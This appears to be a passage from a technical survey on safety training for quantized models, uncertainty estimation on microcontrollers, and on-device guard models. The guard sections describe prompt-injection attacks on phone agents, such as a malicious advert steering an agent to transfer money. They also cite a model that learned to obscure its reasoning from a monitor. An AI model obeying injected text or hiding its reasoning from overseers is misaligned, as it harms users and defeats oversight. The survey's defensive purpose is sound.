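Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. At W4A16, that training cut attack success on HarmBench from 21.0% to 9.0%, and the zeroth-order stage left it there. At W4A4, ordinary training cut the rate from 25.7% to 14.7%, and the zeroth-order stage cut it to 12.3%. Ordinary training used 82 GB of memory, compared with 26 GB for the zeroth-order stage.

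The benefit of choosing particular layers is unclear. At W4A16, applying the zeroth-order stage to all layers reduced attack success to 6.7%, compared with 9.0% for selected layers, but at W4A4 the selected layers did better. Liu and colleagues also found that standard importance scores, one of which Q-resafe uses, often fail to identify the layers most sensitive to rounding.

### How usable and well tested the repairs are

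All four repairs take place before the model ships and, apart from the AWQ version of Q-resafe, need not increase memory use or delay on the device. A developer who ships an open model can usually download the full-precision chat model and its base version. Q-realign is the easiest to run because it needs only about 7 GB of GPU memory. Wee and colleagues used one data-centre GPU, and Chen and colleagues used four. A developer who has only a finished 4-bit file may still be able to use Q-resafe, since Chen and colleagues suggest that another model that behaves safely could supply the preferred answers. The other three methods start from full-precision weights.

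The evidence for each repair comes only from the team that proposed it. Wee and colleagues criticise Q-resafe but did not run it, and Kadadekar tested none of the repairs. The tests also resemble the material used to build the methods. Wee and colleagues tuned and tested on SafetyBench. In some experiments, Chen and colleagues took their ten harmful examples from AdvBench, which was also their test set. Tan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each used different datasets for building and testing, but all of these datasets consisted largely of direct harmful requests.

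None of the four teams measured how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. A repair can lower attack success by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, and tests such as MMLU would not detect this. In the transplant experiment by Zong and colleagues, the feed-forward weights that restored 61 refusals of harmful prompts also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model had wrongly refused. Developers who apply one of these repairs should test the repaired model on harmless requests that sound dangerous as well as on harmful ones.

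## Uncertainty estimates on microcontrollers and other small devices

Even a carefully repaired model makes mistakes, so a device also needs a way to detect likely errors. An uncertainty estimate is a number that accompanies each answer and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. With a good estimate, a hearing aid can ignore a doubtful voice command, and a robot can hand control to a simpler program. The best-known methods run the network several times, which is difficult on a small chip.

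### What an uncertainty estimate measures

Most classifiers produce a rough estimate of their uncertainty. Their last step, softmax, turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest probability serves as the model's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are correct.

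Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 5 points.

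A perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not help identify which of its answers are wrong. For example, a model that is right 84% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 84% confidence for every input. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random uncertainty scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

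A model's uncertainty can come from noise in the input (aleatoric uncertainty) or from gaps in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). If wind drowns out half a word, the recording may fit both "go" and "no", and more training data won't settle which it was. More training data would help when the recording is clear but the speaker has an accent that was missing from the training data. The difference affects what the device should do, since asking the user to repeat the word may help with wind but not with an unfamiliar accent.

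Softmax scores are a poor measure of uncertainty because they only compare the classes the network was trained on. Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, trained a five-layer network to recognise six activities, such as cycling and climbing stairs, from motion sensors. The network assigned high confidence to wrong answers as well as right ones, and even to random data.

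### The main methods and their costs

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often three to five, that start from different random weights and train separately. The device runs them all and averages their probabilities. Disagreement between them is a sign of ignorance. Suppose the average is 50% "go" and 50% "no". If every network gives 50:50, the sound is ambiguous. If half of them are 99% sure of "go" and the other half 99% sure of "no", the networks have learned different rules for this kind of input. A common formula separates the two cases:

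ignorance = H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. In bits, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 for the ambiguous sound and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for the disagreement. Five copies of a 200 KB network take up 1 MB, which is all the flash storage on the nRF52840.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single stored network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. If the device keeps doing this after training, each run gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of the answers shows the uncertainty. This usually takes five to ten runs.

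Evidential networks output amounts of evidence instead of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the network produces two numbers, α for yes and β for no, each at least 1:

probability of yes = α ÷ (α + β)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (α + β)

With α = β = 1, the network has no evidence, so the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With α = β = 10, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is only 0.1 because there is plenty of evidence on both sides. One run gives both the probability and the uncertainty. However, because the network learns from familiar data, its evidence may not be low for an unfamiliar input.

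Early exits are small extra classifiers partway through a network. A device can compare their predictions as a low-compute ensemble, or stop at the first exit whose confidence score is high enough.

Conformal prediction uses any such score to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the average error rate. The developer runs the network on labelled examples that it did not train on and records how badly the correct class fits each one, for example as 1 minus the probability the network gives that class. For a 10% error rate and 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these values. The device then computes the same value for every class on each new input and reports the classes at or below the threshold. This set includes the correct class at least 90% of the time on average, and a set with several classes indicates uncertainty. The device only has to store one number, the threshold.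 The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples, so fog or a different microphone can break it.

The table shows what each method costs for a network that takes 60 ms to run.

| Method | Networks stored | Runs per input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | 60 ms |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 300 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten samples | 1 | 10 | 600 ms |
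| Evidential output | 1, with a different last layer | 1 | about 60 ms |
| Early exits | 1, plus a small classifier per exit | at most 1 | up to slightly more than 60 ms |
| Conformal threshold on softmax | 1, plus one number | 1 | about 60 ms |

If one run of the network takes 60 ms and the deadline is 100 ms, the device can run it only once. Using dropout only in the last layers partly solves this, because the device then computes the earlier layers once and repeats only the last ones for each sample. If the last layers take 5 ms, ten samples take 55 + 10 × 5 = 105 ms, just over the deadline, and eight take 95 ms. But dropout in the last layers doesn't measure uncertainty in the earlier ones.

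Qendro and colleagues approximated dropout in one run of the network. Each layer passes on a mean and a spread for every value instead of a single number, and the device draws random samples only at the end. On two Jetson boards, the method cut running time and energy by a factor of 8 to 28 compared with existing methods, and it used at most 5% more memory than the plain network. It works without retraining on networks that were trained with dropout.

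### How SNAP-UQ works

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, designed a single-run method for microcontrollers. It checks whether activations change from one layer to the next in the way they did on the training data. The device takes these steps:

1. At two points in the network, one about halfway through and one near the end, it compresses a layer's activations into a short summary of 32 to 128 numbers.
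2. A small component called a head, with 8-bit weights, uses the summary to predict the next layer's activations. For each channel it gives an expected value μ and an expected spread s.
3. The network computes the actual activations a as usual, and the device calculates the standardized error, which is the average of ((a − μ) ÷ s)² over all channels.
4. It averages the errors from the two points into one score, S.
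5. It converts S into an uncertainty U between 0 and 1, and declines to answer if U is above a threshold:

U = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁S + b₂m)))

Here m is high when softmax confidence is low or the two most likely classes are nearly tied. The developer fits the constants b₀, b₁ and b₂ in advance.

If the head predicts a value of 2.0 for a channel with a spread of 0.5, an actual value of 2.4 contributes (0.4 ÷ 0.5)² = 0.64, and a value of 4.0 contributes 16. On familiar data, these contributions should average about 1.

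The next layer's activations follow exactly from the previous layer's, so a head with full information could in principle predict them perfectly. The heads make errors because they receive only a short summary, and the errors grow when blur or noise disturbs the usual relationship between that summary and the next layer's activations. The heads learn this relationship without labels of their own.

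### What SNAP-UQ costs

Lamaakal and colleagues measured SNAP-UQ on two classes of microcontroller, using one network that recognised spoken keywords from the Speech Commands dataset and another that sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories.

| Chip and task | Build | Flash | Peak memory | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip, speech | Baseline | 220 KB | 84 KB | 60 ms | 2.1 mJ |
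| | Early-exit ensemble | 360 KB | 132 KB | 85 ms | 3.0 mJ |
| | Deep ensemble | 290 KB | 108 KB | 70 ms | 2.5 mJ |
| | SNAP-UQ | 182 KB | 70 KB | 52 ms | 1.7 mJ |
| Larger chip, images | Baseline | 280 KB | 128 KB | 95 ms | 3.7 mJ |
| | Early-exit ensemble | 540 KB | 190 KB | 110 ms | 4.1 mJ |
| | Deep ensemble | 680 KB | 176 KB | 125 ms | 4.6 mJ |
| | SNAP-UQ | 292 KB | 120 KB | 83 ms | 3.3 mJ |
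| Smaller chip, speech | Baseline | 140 KB | 60 KB | 170 ms | 6.0 mJ |
| | Early-exit ensemble | 320 KB | 104 KB | 240 ms | 8.6 mJ |
| | Deep ensemble | 210 KB | 86 KB | 200 ms | 7.3 mJ |
| | SNAP-UQ | 118 KB | 51 KB | 113 ms | 4.7 mJ |
| Smaller chip, images | Baseline | 180 KB | 92 KB | 260 ms | 9.5 mJ |
| | Both ensembles | did not fit | did not fit | – | – |
| | SNAP-UQ | 158 KB | 85 KB | 178 ms | 6.4 mJ |

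SNAP-UQ adds heads to a network, yet its builds are faster than the baseline in every case and smaller in three of four. The baseline adds a softmax entropy calculation and a small buffer of statistics to the bare network, but these additions can hardly account for the difference. The heads take about 28 KB, so on the larger chip's speech task the rest of the SNAP-UQ build would have to be about 66 KB smaller than the baseline.

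A breakdown of the running time suggests that the networks themselves differed. On the smaller chip's speech task, the main layers took 138 ms of the baseline's 170 ms (81%), but 97 ms of SNAP-UQ's 113 ms (86%). Lamaakal and colleagues say that the main layers take the same time in every build, but they also describe the SNAP-UQ build as 8-bit code that merges several operations into one, so the baseline may not have had the same optimisation. The time spent on the heads is a better measure of how much the method adds. They took 6 to 7% of the running time, or about 6 or 7 ms, which would fit easily in the 40 ms left over in the earlier example.

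Other figures in the paper are also questionable. The deep ensemble took 70 ms for speech, only 10 ms longer than a single network, even though it supposedly consisted of independent copies. The copies must have been much smaller or shared most of their work, so the table probably understates how long a standard ensemble would take. The paper's tables also disagree about a version of SNAP-UQ with a single head position, which took 88 ms in one and 79 ms in another.

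The datasheet cited for the smaller chip lists up to 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of memory. By those limits, the SNAP-UQ build for images would not fit either, because it needs 85 KB of memory. Only the baseline and SNAP-UQ builds for speech would fit.

### How many errors SNAP-UQ detects

Lamaakal and colleagues fed each build a long stream of inputs that began clean and became increasingly distorted. They counted an accuracy drop whenever accuracy over 100 inputs fell more than three standard deviations below normal. On speech, SNAP-UQ detected a drop after a median of 41 inputs, compared with 57 for the deep ensemble and 67 for the baseline. At 52 ms per input, 41 inputs take about two seconds, so this kind of monitoring is better suited to detecting a slowly failing microphone than a single dangerous frame.

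SNAP-UQ also distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the ensembles did. Its AUROC was 0.94 on speech and 0.87 on images, compared with 0.91 and 0.86 for the deep ensemble. The plain baseline already reached 0.90 on speech.

Comparing it with other single-run methods is more informative, because they could all run on the same chip. The energy score uses the overall size of the class scores. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations are from each class's average. ReAct and ASH trim unusual activations before scoring. The table shows the share of wrong answers among the 90% of answers that the device accepted on distorted inputs.

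| Method | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Energy | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| ReAct | 11.1% | 6.2% |
| ASH | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| SNAP-UQ | 10.4% | 5.8% |

SNAP-UQ performed best, but only by 0.6 points on images and 0.3 points on speech. These methods need the same number of runs, but their storage needs differ. Entropy needs almost no storage, Mahalanobis distance needs about 5 KB for a ten-class task, and SNAP-UQ needs 28 KB. Nobody tested whether using those 28 KB for a larger classifier would have prevented more errors.

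The error rates also fall as the device accepts more answers, although they should rise if the score rejects the worst answers first. With SNAP-UQ on images, 12.7% of accepted answers were wrong when the device accepted 80% of its answers, but only 9.6% were wrong when it accepted 95%. All six methods show this pattern on both tasks, which may mean the columns are mislabeled. The ranking of the methods is the same in every column, but the absolute rates are doubtful.

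SNAP-UQ has a larger advantage in false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the inputs during accuracy drops, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of clean images, compared with 7.9% for entropy. On a device that classifies 12 images a second, 4.2% is still about one false alarm every two seconds. A real product would probably have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which would delay its response further.

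### TCUQ and UR2M

Most small devices process a continuous stream, in which consecutive inputs are usually similar. The same group used this in another method, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, tested on similar chips and datasets. TCUQ compares the current input with those one, two and four steps earlier and combines four signals:

- how much the class probabilities have changed
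- how much the network's final activations have changed
- how often the predicted class has changed
- how low the current confidence is

With TCUQ, the device buffers only the activations and probabilities for the last 16 images or 20 sound clips. For a network with 64 final activations and 12 classes, 20 entries take about 1.5 KB at 8 bits per number. Lamaakal and colleagues report that TCUQ is about 50 to 60% smaller and 30 to 45% faster than early-exit and deep ensembles.

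TCUQ compares outputs over time, so it has the opposite weakness to a method that assesses each input separately. If a smear on the lens produces the same wrong answer in every frame, the output looks stable, while a harmless change of scene looks like a fault. A sensor that wakes only once an hour can't use TCUQ.

TCUQ also continually updates its threshold so that a fixed share of recent scores, say 10%, lies above it. This needs no labels on the device, and it stops the device from declining to answer too often. But it only controls how often the device flags an answer, not how often the network is wrong. If fog sets in and the network starts getting 40% of its answers wrong, the scores rise and the device at first flags more answers. The threshold then rises too, and eventually the device again flags about 10% of its answers.

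*UR2M* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) combines evidential outputs with early exits for wearables that detect events such as a heart problem. Its network has a shallow, a medium and a deep part, each with its own output, and the device stops at the first part whose uncertainty is low enough. Several detectors can share the same layers, so adding another type of event requires only a small extra output layer. The chip's software library lacked softplus, a smooth function that keeps outputs positive, so *UR2M* uses the simpler ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

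UR2M ran on chips with 128 KB and 512 KB of memory and used up to 55% less memory than other uncertainty methods. Jia and colleagues suggest that this would let similar detectors run on chips with 64 KB. They also report energy savings of up to 857%. Since savings can't exceed 100%, this presumably means that the least efficient alternative used roughly nine times as much energy. Early exits reduce the average time and energy, but a difficult input still passes through all three parts, so they don't help to meet a hard deadline.

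### What single-run methods give up

An ensemble can detect when different reasonable rules learned from the same data give different answers, whereas a single network has learned only one of those rules. Suppose a keyword detector has learned to tell "on" from "off" by the length of the word, and a user pronounces "on" slowly. The activations may develop from layer to layer just as they do for an ordinary "off", in which case SNAP-UQ would not flag the input. Another network that had learned to use the final consonant would output "on".

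The published comparisons don't show how often a deep ensemble catches errors that SNAP-UQ misses. On heavily motion-blurred images, SNAP-UQ flagged 72% of the wrong answers and the ensemble flagged 61%, but these totals don't show how much the two sets overlap. The ensemble was better calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a calibration error of 1.5 points compared with 2.1 for an enlarged version of SNAP-UQ. It probably wasn't a full-sized ensemble, so a standard one might do better.

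SNAP-UQ and TCUQ both need labelled examples of failures to fit their formulas. SNAP-UQ depends less on these examples, because its raw score S, which needs no fitted formula, detected accuracy drops almost as well as the fitted version. S is not a probability of error, but a developer can set its threshold from ordinary data alone, for example so that it flags the highest 5% of scores.

The choice of test data is a bigger problem. Lamaakal and colleagues set their thresholds on a stream with the same kinds of distortion as the test stream, but different examples. A device in use will encounter faults that nobody simulated, such as a cracked lens or water in the microphone. The datasets were handwritten digits, small photographs and one-second voice commands. Results on these may not carry over to a camera on a moving robot, where out-of-distribution detection is harder.

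Calibration also got much worse on distorted inputs. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the calibration error was 12.4 points for softmax confidence corrected on clean data and 10.8 points for SNAP-UQ. It fell to 9.6 points when the developers included some distorted images in the correction. A 90% confidence on a blurred image may therefore be far too high, even if the device was well calibrated in the laboratory.

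### What compression does to confidence

Compression can change a model's confidence even when its answers stay the same. Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant before softmax. If two classes have scores of 4 and 1, softmax gives the first a probability of 95%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 82%. The right constant depends on the size of the scores, which rounding or pruning can alter. The original network's constant may therefore be wrong for the compressed one.

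The number format also limits how precisely small chips can represent confidence. TensorFlow Lite, which many developers use to run networks on such devices, stores 8-bit softmax outputs in steps of 1/256, so the highest confidence it can represent is 99.6%. A threshold of 99.9% would reject every answer, and all answers with a confidence above 99.6% get the same score.

Evidence on how compression affects a vision network's confidence is limited. Lamaakal and colleagues found that SNAP-UQ's heads detected accuracy drops about as well when stored in 8 bits as in 32. But they left the classifier unchanged, so this doesn't show how compression affects the classifier's own confidence. Their TCUQ paper also cites earlier work in which small networks were often less overconfident than large ones on distorted inputs. Pruning a large network may not make its confidence more reliable, though, since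 the pruned network may stay as overconfident as the original.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, measured language models' confidence directly. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with 11 quantization and pruning methods and asked the models factual questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000. They calculated confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. A phone can calculate this with almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

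Mild compression changed many answers. The table shows the share of Llama's previously correct answers that became wrong, and the model's median confidence in those wrong answers, for questions about obscure and well-known subjects.

| Compression of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers lost | Confidence, obscure subjects | Confidence, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
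| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 22.6% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Compressed models often remain moderately confident in answers that have become wrong, although Wu and colleagues describe them as confident. A well-calibrated model should get about half of its answers at 50% confidence wrong, so these errors alone don't show overconfidence. They also fit the finding by Hua and colleagues that quantization mostly changes answers the model was unsure about. Rejecting answers below 70% confidence would catch most of these errors, but it would also reject some correct answers. The number depends on the model's confidence in the answers that stayed correct, which Wu and colleagues don't report separately.

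Llama's confidence in its lost answers was higher for well-known subjects. But this pattern held in only 55 of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and in 78 on a second set of factual questions.

A low calibration error can be misleading when a model is heavily compressed. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama answered 1% of the PopQA questions correctly, and its median confidence in the answers it had lost was about 3% or slightly higher. A model that is almost always wrong and has almost no confidence is well calibrated but useless. With 2-bit OmniQuant, another quantization method, Llama's accuracy was below 2% but its median confidence in lost answers stayed around 40%, so confidence isn't a reliable way to detect that a model has broken down.

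Calibration error fell in 100 of the 105 combinations on PopQA and never rose by more than half a point. However, Wu and colleagues recalibrated every compressed model separately, using 20% of the questions, or about 2,800 labelled examples. Their results therefore show that a developer can restore calibration after compression, but not how wrong the confidence would be if the developer kept the original model's settings.

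## Guard models and probes that run on the device

An uncertainty estimate can warn that an answer may be wrong, but it can't flag a correct answer that is dangerous, since a language model may be both confident and right about how to forge a prescription. Catching such answers requires a monitor that looks for harm. A developer can run a guard model on the device, call one in the cloud, attach a probe to the activations the main model already computes, or have the main model write out its reasoning and check that text.

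### What each kind of monitor costs

The table compares the four options on a phone with a memory bandwidth of 60 GB/s, running the earlier example model with 8 billion 4-bit weights. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) measured the times for the two guards from the same Snapdragon 8 Elite device. These times are medians for guards that inspect screenshots. The figures for the probe and the reasoning are calculations.

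| Monitor | Extra memory on the phone | Extra time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on the device | 3.9 GB | 4.7 s per check | competes with the main model for memory and battery |
| Guard in the cloud | almost none | 5.1 s per check | needs a network and uploads private data |
| Linear probe | about 8 KB | far less than a millisecond per token | needs access to the activations |
| Written reasoning | about 25 MB of key-value cache, plus whatever reads the text | at least 13 s for 200 tokens | the text may leave out what matters |

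The example model takes at least 0.067 seconds to write each token, so 200 tokens of reasoning take at least 13 seconds. Even with the 85 GB/s memory bandwidth of a recent flagship, they would take more than 9 seconds. Memory traffic for these tokens would also use about 72 joules, based on the energy per byte that Sanyal and colleagues measured on a Jetson.

Few people will wait 13 seconds for a phone assistant to begin its answer, so developers have a strong reason to turn off the reasoning. Doing so would leave nothing for a reasoning monitor to check, even though the check itself would add little delay. The 2-billion-weight guard in the table takes in about 1,000 tokens a second, so it could read 200 tokens of reasoning in about 0.2 seconds.

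Even a device with the resources to generate the reasoning can't fully rely on it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which developers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and the model learned to obscure its reasoning.

### MobileGrail and the case for a guard on the phone

MobileGrail, published in November 2026, guards agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing in its apps. Such an agent might read a malicious advert on the screen, treat its text as an instruction and send money to a stranger. The guard checks each action before the phone carries it out.

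Most earlier guards for phone agents run on servers, so the phone has to upload every screen the agent sees, which can include payments, messages and medical records. A guard on the phone avoids that upload, but the screens stay private only if the agent runs on the phone too. The agent in the main test had 27 billion parameters, too many for most phones even at 4 bits each. If the agent runs in the cloud, its provider already receives the screens, and a local guard only avoids sending them to a second service.

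A phone has little room to store many screenshots, so MobileGrail receives only the current screen and up to three earlier ones. Suppose a user asks the agent to send money to a friend. The agent finds the friend's number in a WhatsApp message at step 2 but picks a different recipient at step 6. By then MobileGrail no longer has the WhatsApp screen, and nothing on the current screen shows that the recipient is wrong.

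To keep such evidence, MobileGrail maintains a recurrent task state, a short text that it updates at every step and reads again at the next. The state records:

- what the user authorised, including details the agent looked up, such as the friend's number
- instructions and actions that the user did not authorise, such as the text of a malicious advert or the choice of the wrong recipient
- operations the agent has completed, so that the guard can notice if it is about to pay the same bill twice

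The guard decides separately whether each action is unsafe and whether to block it. It labels an action unsafe only if the action itself would do the harm, such as pressing Confirm on the transfer at step 9. But it can block the agent as early as the first step that the user's request doesn't explain, which here is the choice of recipient at step 6. Earlier guards used one label for both decisions, so they could step in early only by labelling preparatory steps, such as opening an app, as unsafe. They then blocked ordinary tasks that began the same way.

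Zhang and colleagues built 32 test apps that record the effect of every action, so they could see which step caused an effect such as sending money. They collected 21,605 steps, had Gemini 3.8 Flash explain and judge each one, and trained two small models to imitate its answers. Reinforcement learning then improved the models' timing, with the heaviest penalty for letting a violation through.

The test set contained 210 attacks, 165 of them in apps absent from the training data. Each attack had a harmless counterpart in which the user had authorised the same operations.

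| Guard | Violations recognised and blocked | Violations allowed | Attacks blocked too early | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6, cloud | 87.2% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| OS-Sentinel, an earlier guard, using Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 60.7% | 22.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail, based on Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
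| MobileGrail, based on a 1.6-billion-weight LFM model | 58.3% | 30.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% |

Training turned an unusable small model into a fairly selective one, but its cloud-based teacher model, Gemini, still did much better. The 2-billion-weight guard let through about six times as many violations as Gemini and blocked twice as many harmless tasks. It blocked one harmless task in six, which would annoy most users, but these tasks were designed to resemble attacks, so everyday tasks should cause fewer false alarms.

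The guard seems to rely mostly on the record of what the user authorised. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 35 pairs of matching actions in which the user had authorised only one action. The guard blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the other in 22 pairs, but in only 7 when they trained it without that record. With a free-form summary in place of the record, it got 18 pairs right and wrote 60% more text.

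In the main test, MobileGrail guarded the 27-billion-weight agent on 110 tasks from GhostEI-Bench, which plants attacks in phone apps. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because the guard gives a blocked agent feedback on its error and the agent can continue. Partly successful attacks also rose, from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack that the guard interrupts as a partial success. The total number of attacks that succeeded at least partly therefore fell only from 25 to 21. Attacks on GPT-6-Luna, a stronger agent running without a guard, succeeded fully on 2 tasks and partly on 7.

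The phone version runs at 4 bits and writes only a short explanation. On the Snapdragon 8 Elite, it took a median of 4.7 seconds per action, and one action in ten took more than 7.4 seconds. A task with 20 actions would take about a minute and a half longer. That may be tolerable for a task the user has delegated, but a robot that needs a new command every 33 milliseconds requires a different kind of monitor.

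Memory is also tight. The whole device used up to 6.3 GB with the guard running. Adding a 4 GB assistant would bring the total above 10 GB before the assistant stores any conversation, so the pair would barely fit on a 12 GB phone. The LFM version needs only 1.2 GB for itself, but it takes longer (5.6 seconds) and misses more.

Compressing the guard from 16 bits to 4 reduced the share of violations it recognised and blocked by at most 1.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues timed versions without the reinforcement learning, but the guard in the 110-task test had it and wrote longer explanations. That guard would probably take closer to 6 seconds per action, the median for the timed version with long explanations.

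### Faster guards for text

MobileGrail spends about half its time reading screenshots and text and the other half writing an average of 73 tokens. A guard that only has to label a short prompt can avoid most of both costs. Several teams have built such guards in different ways:

- da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels. One of these, DistilBERT, has 66 million weights, reads the prompt once and outputs seven risk scores.
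- Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, gives every prompt to a fast classifier and sends only the doubtful ones on to a larger network.
- Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, surround the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B with separate checks on the prompt and the answer.
- Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, convert each prompt into 1,024 numbers, find the most similar of about 162,000 stored examples, and let a small classifier decide from the matches.

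The table gives their results, with the phone version of MobileGrail for comparison. The memory figures, except MobileGrail's, are estimates based on the number of weights and stored examples.

| Guard | Hardware | Time per check | Memory | Harmful inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGrail, 4-bit | Snapdragon 8 Elite | 4.7 s | 3.9 GB | 19.0% | 14.3% of tasks |
| DistilBERT | Ryzen 5 5600X (desktop) | 24 ms | 0.3 GB | 22.9% | 10.3% |
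| Distilled Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ryzen 5 5600X (desktop) | 128 ms | 0.5 GB | 29.2% | 3.8% |
| COGNIT-Guard | Xeon processor and Ascend 910C | 42 ms | 0.6 GB for the larger network | 1 of 82 | 0 of 48 |
| SAFESHIELD | not named | 297 ms on harmful prompts | main model plus small classifiers | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| MOMAT | Raspberry Pi 5 | 150 ms for the search alone | 1.3 GB | none on two tests | no added refusals |

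Each team tested on its own prompts, so the guards can't be ranked by their error rates. The fairest comparison is between DistilBERT and Llama Guard 3 8B, the guard used to train it, because both were tested on the same 6,361 prompts. Llama Guard missed 26.4% of the harmful prompts and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the harmless ones. DistilBERT is about 120 times smaller and missed slightly fewer harmful prompts, but it raised twice as many false alarms. Many of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, so ordinary messages should trigger fewer false alarms. DistilBERT was trained only on English, and its categories don't include jailbreaks or prompt injection.

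A guard, like the model it protects, can lose accuracy when compressed. Compressing the distilled Qwen model to 8 bits lowered its score for naming the right kind of harm from 0.503 to 0.467. The table lists the 8-bit version's running time but the full-precision version's error rates, so the version that runs in 128 milliseconds may make more mistakes than the table shows.

A larger guard does not necessarily help much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) compares guards with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. The smaller one missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. For the larger one, the paper gives 7.7% and 4.7% in one table but 9.6% and 3.5% in another. It is therefore unclear which kind of error the extra weights reduce, but average F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both kinds, rose only from 90.9 to about 92. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller guard would take about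 0.4 GB and the larger one 2 GB, so the smaller one makes more sense on a phone. Judging by MobileGrail's reading speed with a larger model from the same Qwen3.5 family, the smaller guard should read a 200-token prompt in 0.2 seconds or less.

Language affects the false-positive rate far more than model size does. The smaller HaloGuard flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger one flagged 60.7% and 52.6%. These rates are too high for a phone maker to ship either guard for those languages at these settings.

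Subject matter can have a similar effect. COGNIT-Guard made one mistake on 130 Chinese prompts, but these resembled the legal and compliance questions in its training data. On 2,100 general safety questions, a version with extra training on general examples was right 65.1% of the time, and Chen's figures imply that it missed 455 of the 694 unsafe questions. A guard that always answered "safe" would have scored 67.0%, since 1,406 of the questions were safe.

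COGNIT-Guard's two-stage design may still be useful on a phone. Its average time follows a simple rule:

average time = time of first stage + share sent on × time of second stage

The first stage took 38.9 milliseconds and settled 123 of the 130 prompts. The other seven took another 50.6 milliseconds each, including communication, which brings the average to 42 milliseconds. That is only about 9 milliseconds faster than sending every prompt straight to the larger network, because the Ascend 910C is a fast data-centre accelerator. On a phone, where the second stage might take 5 seconds, a 25-millisecond first stage that sent only 5% of prompts to the second would cut the average to 0.28 seconds. The slowest checks would still take 5 seconds, so using two stages doesn't help with a hard deadline. An attack that the first stage confidently accepts also never reaches the second.

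SAFESHIELD's average of 297 milliseconds doesn't represent everyday use, because it comes from harmful prompts, most of which the first check stops before the model writes anything. A harmless question about the capital of France took 917 milliseconds. Most prompts on a phone are harmless and would also go through the later checks, one of which generates several versions of the answer and compares them. At a phone's generation speed, that could easily multiply the waiting time. The checks also block more harmless prompts. With them, Qwen3-4B blocked 88.0% of harmful prompts, up from 69.0%, and 10.5% of harmless ones, up from 1.5%.

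MOMAT cut attack success from 32.5% to 0% for Llama 2 7B and from 68.2% to 0% for Mistral 7B, both with 4-bit weights, on a standard set of direct harmful requests. But SelfReminder, a much simpler defence that adds a safety reminder to the prompt, also reached 0% on the Llama model, so these tests can't show whether MOMAT's stored examples are worth their memory. Li and colleagues also report that special memory chips could search the examples for 100 prompts in about 3 microseconds, but that figure comes from a circuit simulation. A Raspberry Pi today needs 150 milliseconds for one prompt, as the table shows.

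Attackers can study any guard that ships on a device for as long as they like. In 2026 researchers bypassed the safeguards on Apple's on-device model, and Apple then patched them.

### Probes on activations

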